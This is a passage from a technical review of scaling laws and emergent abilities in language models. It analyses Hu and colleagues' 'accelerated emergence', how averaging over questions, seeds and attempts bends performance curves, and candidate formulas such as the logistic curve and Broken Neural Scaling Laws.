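The relation between loss and pass rate also tests the assumption that one correct answer dominates. If the reference answer were the only way to pass, −ln P would equal the summed loss on its tokens. On Date Understanding, where the answer is a date in a set format, Hu and colleagues found −ln P to be 0.96 times the summed loss, so the assumption nearly holds. The factor is 0.43 on Emoji Movie and 0.22 or 0.23 on HumanEval, depending on the series. A program with a summed loss of 20 has a probability of about two in a billion of being generated word for word, but the HumanEval relation gives a pass rate of 1.2 percent, presumably because many other programs also pass the tests. Multiplying −ln P by a constant shifts F up or down without changing its shape, so F can still follow a straight line even where the assumption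 fails badly.

### The definition

Hu and colleagues treat the pass rate as a continuous function of N, the number of parameters outside the model's embedding table (which turns each token into a list of numbers). They sort scaling curves by the shape of F plotted against log N:

- If F is linear, the task follows the task scaling law, and they call this scaling law growth.
- If F is convex, its fall slows down as models grow. They call this sub-scaling law growth.
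- If F is concave, its fall speeds up. They call this super-scaling law growth, or accelerated emergence.

A curve with both convex and concave parts counts as mixed growth. Acceleration means that the second derivative of F with respect to log N is negative.

In the preprint, Hu and colleagues defined emergent abilities in general by the concave shape and claimed "concrete evidence" that such abilities exist. The final version uses the narrower term "accelerated emergence". This avoids a problem with the preprint's definition, which would have excluded Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent task, because its F is linear.

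The shape of F also depends on what goes on the horizontal axis. Replacing parameters with compute halves the slope everywhere, so the shape stays the same. Counting the embedding table would change the shape, because the table makes up a larger share of a small model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, including it would make the local slope about 18 percent steeper between the two smallest models but only 2 percent steeper between the two largest, which would remove some of the apparent acceleration.

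The definition does not require a model to improve throughout. If performance worsens with scale and then recovers, F rises and then falls, which is also a concave curve.

### Eight tests of in-context learning

The accelerating curves come from a group of eight BIG-Bench tasks called Unnatural In-context Learning. Each prompt contains four worked examples of an odd rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new input. The inputs and outputs are unlike ordinary text, so a model cannot rely much on what it has memorised. Hu and colleagues took 20 questions from each task, sampled up to 100,000 answers per question and counted only exact matches as correct. They do not state which of their two series of models they tested.

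| Task | Example of the rule | Shape of F |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2015-10-22 becomes !10!22!2015! | Concave |
| Dates with Unnatural Form | !08!24!1984! becomes 1984-08-24 | Concave |
| Identity | a, b, c, d, e stays the same | Concave |
| Reverse Natural Content | t, u, o, b, a becomes a, b, o, u, t | Concave |
| 2-digits | 10 - 10 = becomes 20 | Concave, with inverse scaling |
| Reverse to Natural Content | r, o, o, m, s becomes s, m, o, o, r | Slightly convex, with missing data |
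| Dates with Unnatural Content | 96980-49665-10674 becomes !49665!10674!96980! | Missing data for small models |
| Dates with Unnatural Form and Content | !49665!10674!96980! becomes 96980-49665-10674 | Missing data for small models |

Five of the eight tasks are counted as accelerating, but one of them is 2-digits, where pass rates stay between about 0.6 and 2 percent and Hu and colleagues describe inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse. This fits the definition but has little to do with a capability that improves rapidly. The other four accelerate upward, and two of them, Dates and Dates with Unnatural Form, are the same conversion in opposite directions. The tasks are also all of one type, so the results provide little evidence about arithmetic, programming or reasoning.

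Dates is the clearest case. Hu and colleagues describe the other curves as "a bit twisty", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that all five are strictly concave. Strict concavity requires the slope to steepen at every step, and an irregular curve will usually fail to do that somewhere.

Some of the steepest parts of these curves lie where the models are almost perfect. The F axis runs down to −6 on the Dates plot and −12.5 on the Identity plot, which correspond to pass rates of 99.75 and 99.9996 percent. F greatly magnifies small differences at these high pass rates. Improving from 99 to 99.9 percent lowers F by 2.3, while improving from 1 to 10 percent lowers it by only 0.7. A strong bend in F can therefore mean that the last few errors are disappearing quickly, rather than the sudden first successes that most people mean by emergence.

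PassUntil, as described, cannot measure pass rates this high. With r = 2 and 20 questions, the highest possible score below 100 percent occurs when a model needs one extra draw on one question. The average is then 98.3 percent, and F is −4.1. The next possible score is 100 percent, where F is minus infinity. Any measured points below −4.1 must come from larger samples or from some numerical substitute for a perfect score. The axis may also extend that far only to show the fitted curve. This uncertainty matters for a claim about curvature because the points at the end of a curve strongly affect how much it appears to bend.

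At the other end, three tasks lack results for one or two of the smallest models, which never produced a correct answer. Hu and colleagues left these cases for future work, but the zeros still limit how high the pass rates could be. If a model fails 100,000 times on each of 20 questions, its average pass rate is probably below 1.5 in a million, so F is above about 2.6. A statistical fit can use such a limit without an exact value. Here, though, it would do little to show whether the trend is straight or curved, because pass rates of one in a billion and one in a million differ by only 0.4 in F, and a steep straight line would satisfy the limit as easily as a curve.

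### What it would take to reject the straight line

No measured curve is perfectly straight, so a bend on a plot is not enough to reject the task scaling law for a task. Researchers would also need to show that the bend is larger than errors in the data can explain, and that accounting for it helps predict the performance of models not used in the fit.

Hu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much F varies between models of the same size, so each point on a curve seems to represent a single model. Their HumanEval data suggest that the variation can be large. On one of the easier questions, the pass rate rose from 5 to 35 percent between the 0.1B and 0.2B models, barely changed at 0.5B, and then rose to 57 percent and then 80 percent. F scatters around its best-fitting straight line by about 0.28 on this question, and the noise from 1,600 draws would explain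 at most about a quarter of that. The rest could come from how the pass rate on this question changes with scale or from chance differences between training runs, and only more runs could separate the two. The training loss of the two largest models spiked and then recovered, but nobody knows whether every skill recovered equally well.

Hu and colleagues report standard errors for the individual pass rates, which they calculated by bootstrapping. They drew 20 questions at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, recalculated the pass rate, and did this 100 times. The spread of the results measures how much the pass rate depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it varies between training runs. It can also be unreliable when one question accounts for most of the correct answers, because about 36 percent of the redrawn sets will not contain that question.

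Error bars on individual points also do not give an error bar for the curvature. All seven models answered the same 20 questions, so an unusually easy question raises every point at once. A better method would be to draw a set of these questions, recalculate the curve, measure its curvature, and repeat this many times. The original data would be enough for this, but the result would not capture variation between training runs.

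By a rough calculation, the local slope on HumanEval would have to change by about 0.37 between the smallest model and the largest to be distinguishable from noise, and the overall slope is only 0.29. This assumes that each of the seven values of F has an independent error of 0.1, which at a pass rate of 1 percent is about the difference between 1 and 1.5 percent. Fitting a quadratic curve then gives the change in slope a standard error of about 0.18. The straightness of the HumanEval curve is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since the slope could double across the range without being reliably detected. A bend may be much easier to detect on Dates. If the Dates points cover most of the plotted axis, F falls by about 8, for an average slope of 1.9, and a bend of the same relative size would stand out clearly.

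Hu and colleagues report that a curve blending two straight lines fits the data more closely than a single straight line. The blend has four parameters to the line's two and can reproduce any line by making its two components identical, so its best fit is never worse and nearly always better. A comparison therefore needs to penalize the extra parameters, but Hu and colleagues give no test that does. With seven points, an approximate F-test at the 5 percent level would favor the blend only if it reduced the line's squared error to about a seventh. The corrected Akaike information criterion, which adjusts for small samples, would require a reduction by a factor of about 3,000, mostly because seven models are too few to support a four-parameter curve.

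For this reason, predicting the results of larger models would be the most convincing test. Hu and colleagues held back the 2.4B model for the tasks that follow a straight line, but not for the accelerating ones, and they acknowledge that they fitted those curves rather than predicted them. They could have fitted both formulas to the six smaller models and checked which better predicted the seventh. A model with 10 billion parameters or more would be a harder test, and they list the lack of one among their limitations. On tasks where the pass rate is already close to 100 percent, however, a larger model would have almost no room to show further acceleration, so the test would need harder versions of those tasks.

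There is a reasonable case that Dates departs from the task scaling law, because it improves smoothly and the drop in F appears large. The case is weaker for the irregular curves, and the paper does not establish how common acceleration is or whether it continues in larger models.

### Later tests of the baseline

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of accelerated emergence on larger models, although a paper on another subject could contain a relevant result.

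The closest later test of the baseline is *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which studies pass rates on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and fits −log(pass@k) with a scaling law in both parameters and training tokens. This law is a broader version of the task scaling law, and by eye it fits the full range of models more tightly than a formula based on compute alone. To check its predictions, the researchers left out the models trained with the most compute. The five fitted constants stabilized only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. The models in Hu and colleagues' experiments span slightly less than two orders of magnitude in parameters.

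The same paper also predicts pass rates from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, much as Hu and colleagues did for hard questions. It relates the logarithms of the two quantities by a power law with an added constant, whereas Hu and colleagues treated them as proportional. The relation fits models trained with little compute well, but its errors are comparatively large for some checkpoints, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* warns that it may extrapolate poorly to the most capable models. These results support a power law in −log P as a working baseline on one more task. They compare ways of predicting a pass rate and do not test whether F is concave.

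The regression itself also calls for caution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) criticises fitting straight lines on log-log axes to predict how pass@k grows with the number of attempts, and attributes poor predictions to statistical flaws in that approach. It instead models the spread of pass rates across questions with a beta-binomial distribution. Its horizontal axis is the number of attempts on one model, but a similar concern applies to F. An ordinary regression treats every point as equally reliable, whereas the error in F depends heavily on the pass rate. An error of half a percentage point can move F by as much as 0.7 when the pass rate is 99 percent, but by less than 0.02 when it is 50 percent. Modelling the counts of correct and incorrect answers directly would weight each point properly and could include the models that never succeeded.

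## How averaging over questions, runs and attempts bends a curve

The task scaling law describes the chance that a model answers one question correctly in one attempt. A published score usually combines many questions, and sometimes several training runs or several attempts at each question. Combining them can make F accelerate even when each question alone gives a straight line.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

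Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Every question follows the task scaling law with the same exponent α, but the coefficient c is 1 for the easy questions and 10 for the hard ones. The average pass rate is then:

P = ½ exp(−N^(−α)) + ½ exp(−10N^(−α))

Each half of the test on its own would give a straight line with slope −α. The table shows the average for α = 0.3, with N in units of about 30 million parameters.

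| Parameters | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average | F of the average | Local slope of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 25% | 0.0001% | 12% | 0.74 | 0.67α |
| 100 million | 50% | 0.09% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.51α |
| 1 billion | 70% | 3% | 37% | 0.00 | 0.48α |
| 10 billion | 84% | 17% | 50% | −0.38 | 0.65α |
| 100 billion | 92% | 41% | 66% | −0.89 | 0.82α |
| 1 trillion | 96% | 64% | 80% | −1.50 | 0.91α |

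The local slope falls to a minimum of 0.46α at roughly 450 million parameters and then climbs towards α. Small models almost never solve the hard questions, so their average score cannot rise much above 50 percent. This ceiling flattens F just as an irreducible loss of 0.69 would. Once larger models start to solve the hard questions, the ceiling disappears and F steepens again. A researcher whose largest model had 450 million parameters would report a slowdown, while one whose smallest model was that size would report that the local slope had almost doubled.

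Differences in exponent among the tokens of one answer can only make F convex, but averaging pass rates over questions can make it convex or concave. In the 20-question tests of Hu and colleagues, a few much harder questions would be enough to bend F.

At any given scale, the local slope of the average pass rate cannot exceed the largest local slope among the questions. This is because a question with pass rate p and local slope s improves by s × p(−log p) per unit of log N, and p(−log p) is concave, so its average over the questions is never greater than its value at the average pass rate. If every question has a slope of α and the test as a whole has a slope of 1.5α, something other than a mix of difficulties must be making the test's slope steeper.

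### Groups of questions that move in opposite directions

All the questions in this example get easier as models grow, but on some real tests, larger models at first do worse on some questions. Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo, in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks where accuracy stays flat and then climbs, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions on school, university and professional subjects.

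They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gave to the listed options. A perfect score is zero. To measure a question's difficulty, they averaged its score over the models below the "emergence threshold", the amount of training compute at which accuracy starts to climb. They identified this threshold by eye from the accuracy plot, and for MMLU it was about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. They then sorted the questions by difficulty into ten equal groups.

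Scores on the easiest questions rose with compute, fell, and then rose again, a pattern Wu and Lo call an inverted U followed by steady improvement. Scores on the hardest questions followed a U shape. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score barely moved. Near the threshold, scores on the easy questions began to rise again, and the overall score climbed because both groups were improving.

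For example, when asked what people make from cacao seeds, a 70-million-parameter model gave "chocolate" a probability of 37 percent. A 160-million-parameter model from the same family gave it 71 percent, and a 1-billion-parameter model gave it 32 percent. One of the hardest questions was in which direction heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18 percent and gave 29 percent to the option that would be correct without the word "not".

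Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a simpler task, such as answering while ignoring a negation, which misleads them on hard questions. For easy questions, they point to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger.

Confident guessing could also produce part of this pattern. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.56 on every question. Suppose a somewhat larger model still does no better than chance, but puts 70 percent on one option and 10 percent on each of the others. It scores −0.09 when the 70 percent option is correct and −0.81 when it is not. If several models put the most probability on the same options, sorting questions by the models' scores will put those where that option is correct in the easiest group and those where it is wrong in the hardest. The easiest group then appears to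 improve with scale and the hardest to get worse, while the average over all questions only moves from −0.56 to −0.63.

This is a concern because Wu and Lo plotted the scores of the same small models they had used to measure difficulty. Their easiest group includes a question about how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The correct answer was 90 percent, and small models gave it an average probability of 44 percent, but it was also the first option listed. Measuring difficulty with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would show how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

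Their additional tests support parts of the account:

- On three tasks without a sudden rise, including the science questions of ARC, the opposing trends did not appear.
- When they used accuracy for both the sorting and the plots, the easiest group still showed an inverted U, but accuracy on the hardest questions fell to almost zero and stayed there instead of recovering.
- When they used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share among the listed options, the declines on the arithmetic and Persian-language tasks vanished. On those two tasks, the U shape reflects how models divide probability among the options, and the correct answer itself never became less probable.

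Wu and Lo also forecast performance from the two trends, using a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. They divided the questions into three groups by difficulty and used only models below the threshold. They fitted the easy group with a fifth-degree polynomial, which can rise, fall and rise again, and the hard group with a second-degree polynomial, which can make a single U. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy with a straight-line fit. On MMLU, this forecast captured the coming rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but did not capture the acceleration.

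These forecasts benefited from hindsight, because Wu and Lo chose the cutoff knowing where accuracy would start to climb and chose the polynomials after seeing the trends. Other polynomials, of degree 7 for easy questions or degrees 4 and 6 for hard ones, forecast poorly. On MMLU, lowering the cutoff from about 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP also made the forecast from the fifth-degree polynomial poor. The grouping helps explain why an average stays flat, but someone who had not yet seen the rise would find it harder to predict one this way.

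### Training runs that either succeed or fail

If training sometimes produces a model with a skill and sometimes one without it, a curve with one model per size depends partly on luck. Suppose a successful run always passes a test and a failed run never does, and that the odds of success triple with every tenfold increase in N:

| Parameters | Successful runs (also the mean score) | F of the mean | Most common result |
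|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 0.83 | Fails |
| 100 million | 25% | 0.33 | Fails |
| 1 billion | 50% | −0.37 | Even split |
| 10 billion | 75% | −1.25 | Succeeds |
| 100 billion | 90% | −2.25 | Succeeds |

The chance of success changes gradually, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 100 percent. The mean score accelerates under Hu and colleagues' definition, because F drops by 0.51, 0.69, 0.88 and 1.00. Every model in the example has a pass rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so this acceleration describes only the population of training runs.

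A researcher who trained one model at each of the five sizes would have a 61 percent chance of seeing a clean jump, in which every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The jump could come between any two neighboring sizes. In another 38 percent of cases, at least one model would fail even though a smaller one had succeeded.

Small networks do behave roughly like this on some tasks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, which they later renamed *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of transformers at each of many sizes. They used two tasks that test whether a network can handle longer sequences than it saw in training:

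- **Addition.** Networks trained on sums of up to 35 digits had to solve 40-digit sums. They wrote the answer in reverse order, with markers to line up the digits. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each size.
- **Counting.** Given a first and a last number, a network had to write out every number in between. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences 60. There were 250 seeds at each size.

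At many sizes, the runs clustered around a high accuracy and a low one, with few in between. As the networks got wider or deeper, the most common accuracy on addition jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached 20 percent accuracy. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both mostly rose gradually, even at the size where the most common accuracy jumped.

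In the smallest networks, however, every run failed, and the second peak appeared abruptly when Zhao and colleagues went from two layers to three, or from one attention head per layer to two. (An attention head is a component that lets each token draw on information from earlier ones.) They interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. But adding one layer is the smallest possible step in depth, and going from one head to two doubles the width, so the experiment cannot show how sharp the change would be on a finer scale.

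On the counting task, networks of a fixed depth got worse on average as they became wider, then recovered. Successful runs (those with at least 50 percent accuracy) kept improving throughout, and the average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. An average can show inverse scaling even while the models that have learned the skill are getting better at it.

Exact-match scoring can create two peaks by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token in a sequence, averaged over many sequences. This continuous measure still had two peaks on both tasks, most clearly on addition.

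#### Evidence from language models

To test language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions. Across up to 80 restarts, MMLU scores formed separate clusters, while the distribution of training losses had a single smooth peak. The clusters appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers as well as in accuracy. Because the runs share most of an already trained network, the result shows that relearning the test can succeed or fail by chance, but not how much complete training runs would differ.

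They also trained small transformers from scratch to turn artificial English statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct, or move the first one. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". With three layers, accuracy clustered around 70 percent. With six, most runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero, so the larger networks applied a rule consistently but did not all learn the same one. When Zhao and colleagues instead varied the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule, the mean jumped from almost zero to about 80 percent at a share of 10 percent, so averaging over many seeds does not always produce a smooth curve.

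In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined complete training runs of Pythia, a family of public research models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply the missing token. With some seeds, the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. On average, larger models learned it earlier in training.

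Within a single run, the probability of the correct token usually stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied between seeds and between questions of the same task, so an average over either would rise more gradually than the individual curves. Baherwani and colleagues found similar behaviour on three other elementary tasks, but they used a single question for most of their analysis and no model above a billion parameters. Ten seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty, because even if a quarter of all runs failed at some size, ten successes in a row would still happen about 6 percent of the time.

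Broader benchmarks seem much less sensitive to the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia runs, again with ten seeds at each of the same five sizes, and found that accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. On the four tasks where every model beat chance, the paper counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Only two runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters, and they were also the only runs whose training loss spiked.

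The search for outliers would miss the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe, because if ten runs split evenly into two groups, each run lies about one standard deviation from the mean, however far apart the groups are. The narrow spread of accuracies in the plots is better evidence of stability, but it doesn't mean that the models are interchangeable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured an agreement between seeds of about 0.5 on individual multiple-choice answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models can reach similar total scores while getting different questions right, so luck matters more for a test of one narrow skill than for a broad benchmark.

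### Two attempts instead of one

Some evaluations report pass@k, which gives credit if any of k attempts is correct. For independent attempts with a pass rate of P, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

Suppose P follows the task scaling law exactly. The table compares one attempt with two on the same question.

| Pass rate, one attempt | Pass rate, two attempts | F, one attempt | F, two attempts | Local slope, two attempts |
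|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.93 | 1.83 | 1.11α |
| 1% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.17α |
| 10% | 19% | 0.83 | 0.51 | 1.31α |
| 50% | 75% | −0.37 | −1.25 | 1.61α |
| 90% | 99% | −2.25 | −4.60 | 1.91α |
| 99% | 99.99% | −4.60 | −9.21 | 1.99α |

With one attempt, the local slope is α throughout. With two attempts, it starts close to α and rises towards 2α, so a task with no acceleration fits the definition of accelerated emergence. A second attempt roughly doubles a tiny pass rate, which has little effect on its logarithm. When the pass rate is high, the remaining error is squared because the model fails only if both attempts fail, and this doubles the slope on log-log axes. With k attempts, the slope rises towards kα.

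Requiring the model to be right on both attempts does not bend the curve this way. The pass rate becomes P², so −log P doubles and F moves up by log 2, about 0.69, while its slope stays the same. Two laboratories could therefore run the same models on the same questions and disagree about acceleration because one counts a success on either attempt and the other requires both. Researchers need to fix the scoring rule before they interpret the curvature, and to use the same number of attempts for every model. PassUntil avoids this problem because it estimates the single-attempt pass rate.

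*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined how success changes when the model stays the same and the number of attempts, k, grows. The formula implies that the chance of failing any one question falls exponentially with k, but earlier researchers had found that when pass@k is averaged over many questions, −log(pass@k) falls only as a power law in k. Results from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems showed both patterns, exponential for each problem and close to a power law for the average.

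This happens because the questions differ in difficulty. If single-attempt pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average chance of failing all k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts therefore leave 10 percent of the questions unsolved, whereas a single question with a pass rate of 50 percent would have a 0.2 percent chance of staying unsolved. After many attempts, nearly all the failures come from a few very hard questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the average failure rate follows a power law k^(−b) if the density of pass rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. One can then infer from the shape of the average curve how many very hard questions the test contains, but not how the model improves on any one of them.

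### Checking one question at a time

To test whether a mixture of difficulties explains the acceleration, researchers can plot F separately for each question. This takes many samples. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 answers contain about ten correct ones, which determines F to within about 0.05. Collecting that many answers from seven models on each of 20 questions would require 1.4 million in total. The mixture explains the acceleration if the curves for individual questions are straight and only the average bends, but not if the local slope also grows on individual questions.

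Each size also needs several seeds. The standard error of the share of successful runs is at most 16 percentage points with ten seeds and at most 3.5 with 200. Researchers should publish the individual results too, because a mean alone cannot show whether the runs form one group or two, even when it covers more than 1,000 seeds, as one does for four-digit addition.

The score for each question should come from a single attempt. If a laboratory has published only pass@k for a question, the single-attempt rate can be calculated as 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k). This formula does not work on the average for a whole test. A model with an average pass@2 of 50 percent might solve every question on 29 percent of single attempts, or it might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest, which gives a single-attempt average of 50 percent.

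## Which formulas can fit a curve that speeds up

If F for a single question still bends after researchers have ruled out averaging as the cause, the task scaling law is the wrong formula for that question. Several existing formulas bend in the required direction, including the logistic curve, which has only two adjustable constants, the same number as the task scaling law.

### Six formulas and their shapes

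Let x be the quantity that researchers increase, and let y be a quantity that falls as models improve, such as the loss, the error rate or −log P. The local slope of y is how fast log y falls per unit of log x. If y is −log P, then log y is F, and accelerated emergence means that the curve steepens on log-log axes.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compares a new formula with four older ones. The simplest is the power law, y = ax^(−b), which is a straight line with slope −b on log-log axes. Adding a positive constant c gives y = ax^(−b) + c, the form of the loss scaling law, which flattens as y approaches c.

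The shifted power law adds a constant to the scale instead:

y = a(x + d)^(−b) + c

While x is much smaller than d, increasing x barely changes x + d, so y stays nearly flat. Once x is much larger than d, the curve is close to an ordinary power law. If c is zero, the local slope is bx/(x + d), which climbs from 0 to b, so one extra constant is enough to make a curve accelerate on log-log axes. Caballero and colleagues also write the formula with 1/x in place of x and a positive exponent. In that version, the slope starts at b and shrinks to zero, so the curve flattens instead. Anyone who refits the older formulas needs to know which version a result refers to.

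In 2022, Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a formula that includes the error rate of random guessing, ε0, and the lowest error rate that any amount of scale can reach, ε∞:

(y − ε∞) / (ε0 − y)^a = bx^(−c)

For a model that is only guessing, ε0 − y is close to zero, so the left side is very large and x must be small. As x grows, y falls from ε0 and eventually levels off at ε∞. The formula gives only one scale for each error rate, so it cannot describe a curve that goes down, up and down again, which reaches the same error rate at more than one scale.

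The logistic curve is a special case of this formula. When a = 1, ε0 = 1 (guessing always fails) and ε∞ = 0 (a large enough model always succeeds), the formula becomes P/(1 − P) = x^c/b. The left side is the odds of success, so on a logistic curve the odds follow a power law.

The last column of the table shows whether y can fall slowly at first and then faster on ordinary axes, as the error rate does when a score suddenly rises.

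| Formula | Constants | Shape on log-log axes | Slow start on ordinary axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | Straight | No |
| Power law plus a positive constant | 3 | Flattens | No |
| Shifted power law (first version) | 4 | Steepens, then flattens if c is positive | No |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | 5 | Steepens, then flattens | Yes |
| Logistic curve, as an error rate | 2 | Steepens | Yes, if the odds grow faster than x |
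| Broken Neural Scaling Law with n breaks | 3n + 3 | Any sequence of bends | Yes |

### Why adding power laws cannot steepen a curve

Adding power laws that fall at different rates produces a curve that slows down rather than speeds up. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of two falling power laws can only flatten on log-log axes. The slower-falling terms gradually make up most of the total, as they do when an answer's tokens have different exponents.

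The rate of flattening has a simple form. If term i has exponent ci and makes up a share wi of the total, the local slope is s = Σ wici, and its change per unit of log x is:

ds/d log x = −(Σ wici² − s²)

The expression in brackets is the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative, so s never grows. A positive constant counts as a power law with an exponent of zero. So if a model's total loss is the sum of its losses on many skills, and each of those losses follows its own power law, the total cannot accelerate on log-log axes.

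A sum of power laws also bends gradually unless its exponents are far apart. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.1, x has to grow about 6,600-fold for the slow term's share of the total to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

Combining two terms by adding their reciprocals makes a curve steepen. If 1/y = 1/y1 + 1/y2, then y stays close to the smaller of y1 and y2, so y eventually follows the one that falls faster. Caballero and colleagues use this formula for the limit set by random guessing. When y1 is a constant error rate of 1 and y2 is a power law, the result is exactly the logistic curve. The two-circuit formula of Hu and colleagues steepens for a similar reason, because the circuit that improves faster eventually dominates the score.

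### A logistic curve counts as accelerated emergence

Suppose the odds of success follow a power law, P/(1 − P) = (N/N0)^β, where N0 is the size at which the model succeeds half the time. The pass rate then rises by βP(1 − P) per unit of log N. Writing u for −ln P, so that F = log u, the local slope of F is:

β(1 − P)/u = β × (1 − e^(−u))/u

The fraction (1 − e^(−u))/u is the average height of the curve e^(−t) between t = 0 and t = u. Because the curve is falling, a shorter interval has a higher average. As the model grows, P rises and u shrinks, so the fraction increases. The local slope of F therefore grows at every scale, from near zero towards β, and F is concave throughout.

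The table shows a logistic curve that starts at a pass rate of 0.01 percent, with odds that rise tenfold for every tenfold increase in N (β = 1).

| Parameters | Odds of success | Pass rate | F | Average local slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.22 | |
| 100 million | 1 to 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.93 | 0.12 |
| 1 billion | 1 to 100 | 0.99% | 1.53 | 0.18 |
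| 10 billion | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 100 billion | 1 to 1 | 50% | −0.37 | 0.54 |

The local slope more than quadruples, although the odds grow at a constant rate. Conversely, in the earlier worked example of the task scaling law, F fell at a constant rate, but the odds grew 148-fold over the first step, 13-fold over the second and 4.5-fold over the third. Someone who treated the logistic curve as standard would conclude that progress was slowing.

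Whether a skill improves "faster than any standard function" therefore depends on which functions count as standard. One advantage of the task scaling law as a baseline is that Hu and colleagues derived it from the loss scaling law. If F bends towards acceleration, some assumption in that derivation must be wrong for the task, which is useful to know but doesn't make the growth exceptional.

For Dates, researchers could compare a logistic curve directly with a straight line. Both have the same number of constants, so the comparison would not need the correction for extra flexibility that Hu and colleagues' blend of two lines would require.

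### The Broken Neural Scaling Law

The formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, or BNSL, joins several power laws end to end. The joins are called breaks. With n breaks, the formula is:

y = a + bx^(−c0) × Π (1 + (x/di)^(1/fi))^(−ci fi)

The symbol Π means that the brackets for breaks 1 to n are multiplied together. The constants have the following roles:

- **a** is the limit that y approaches at very large scale.
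- **b** sets the height of the curve.
- **c0** is the slope of the first segment. It is zero if the curve starts with a flat stretch of random guessing.
- **ci** is the change in slope at break i. A positive value makes the curve steeper, and a negative one makes it flatter or even reverses its direction.
- **di** is the scale at which break i occurs.
- **fi** sets how gradual the break is. A small value makes it sharp.

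When a curve has one break and no limit (a = 0), the bracket is close to 1 for x far below d, so the curve is close to bx^(−c0). For x far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c1), so the slope becomes c0 + c1. If c0 is 0.1, c1 is 0.5 and f is 0.5, the local slope is 0.105 at x = d/10, 0.35 at the break (x = d) and 0.595 at x = 10d. The middle 80 percent of the change in slope happens as x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 9 here but would be 81 with f = 1 and 1.6 with f = 0.1.

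Two of the earlier formulas are special cases of BNSL with one break. The shifted power law has c0 = 0 and f = 1. The error rate of a logistic curve has c0 = 0, c1 = β and f = 1/β, so a steeper logistic curve always has a sharper break. BNSL allows any combination of steepness and sharpness. With more than one break, it can also fit the changes of direction in double descent.

Because of this flexibility, we can learn little from a close fit alone. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that BNSL can match any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, though they report that a few are often enough. They also define emergent behaviour as any scaling curve with at least one break, so a curve that only flattens counts as emergent, and they note that nearly all of their plots qualify. They treat a large change in slope at a sharp break as the extreme case, which is closer to what most people mean by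 the term.

A plot of error rates can also show a break when F has no bend. When the pass rate is tiny, the error rate is close to 100 percent and hardly moves. Under the task scaling law, the local slope of the error rate therefore climbs from zero to α, even though F is a straight line. A BNSL fit to those error rates would show a steepening break, but the task would not count as accelerated emergence. Testing for acceleration in the sense of Hu and colleagues requires fitting BNSL to −log P.

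### How well BNSL predicts larger runs

Predicting data left out of the fit is a better test of BNSL, because it can fit almost anything. Caballero and colleagues used a benchmark of scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released. They fitted each formula to the smaller training runs, then measured its error on the larger ones by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and actual values.

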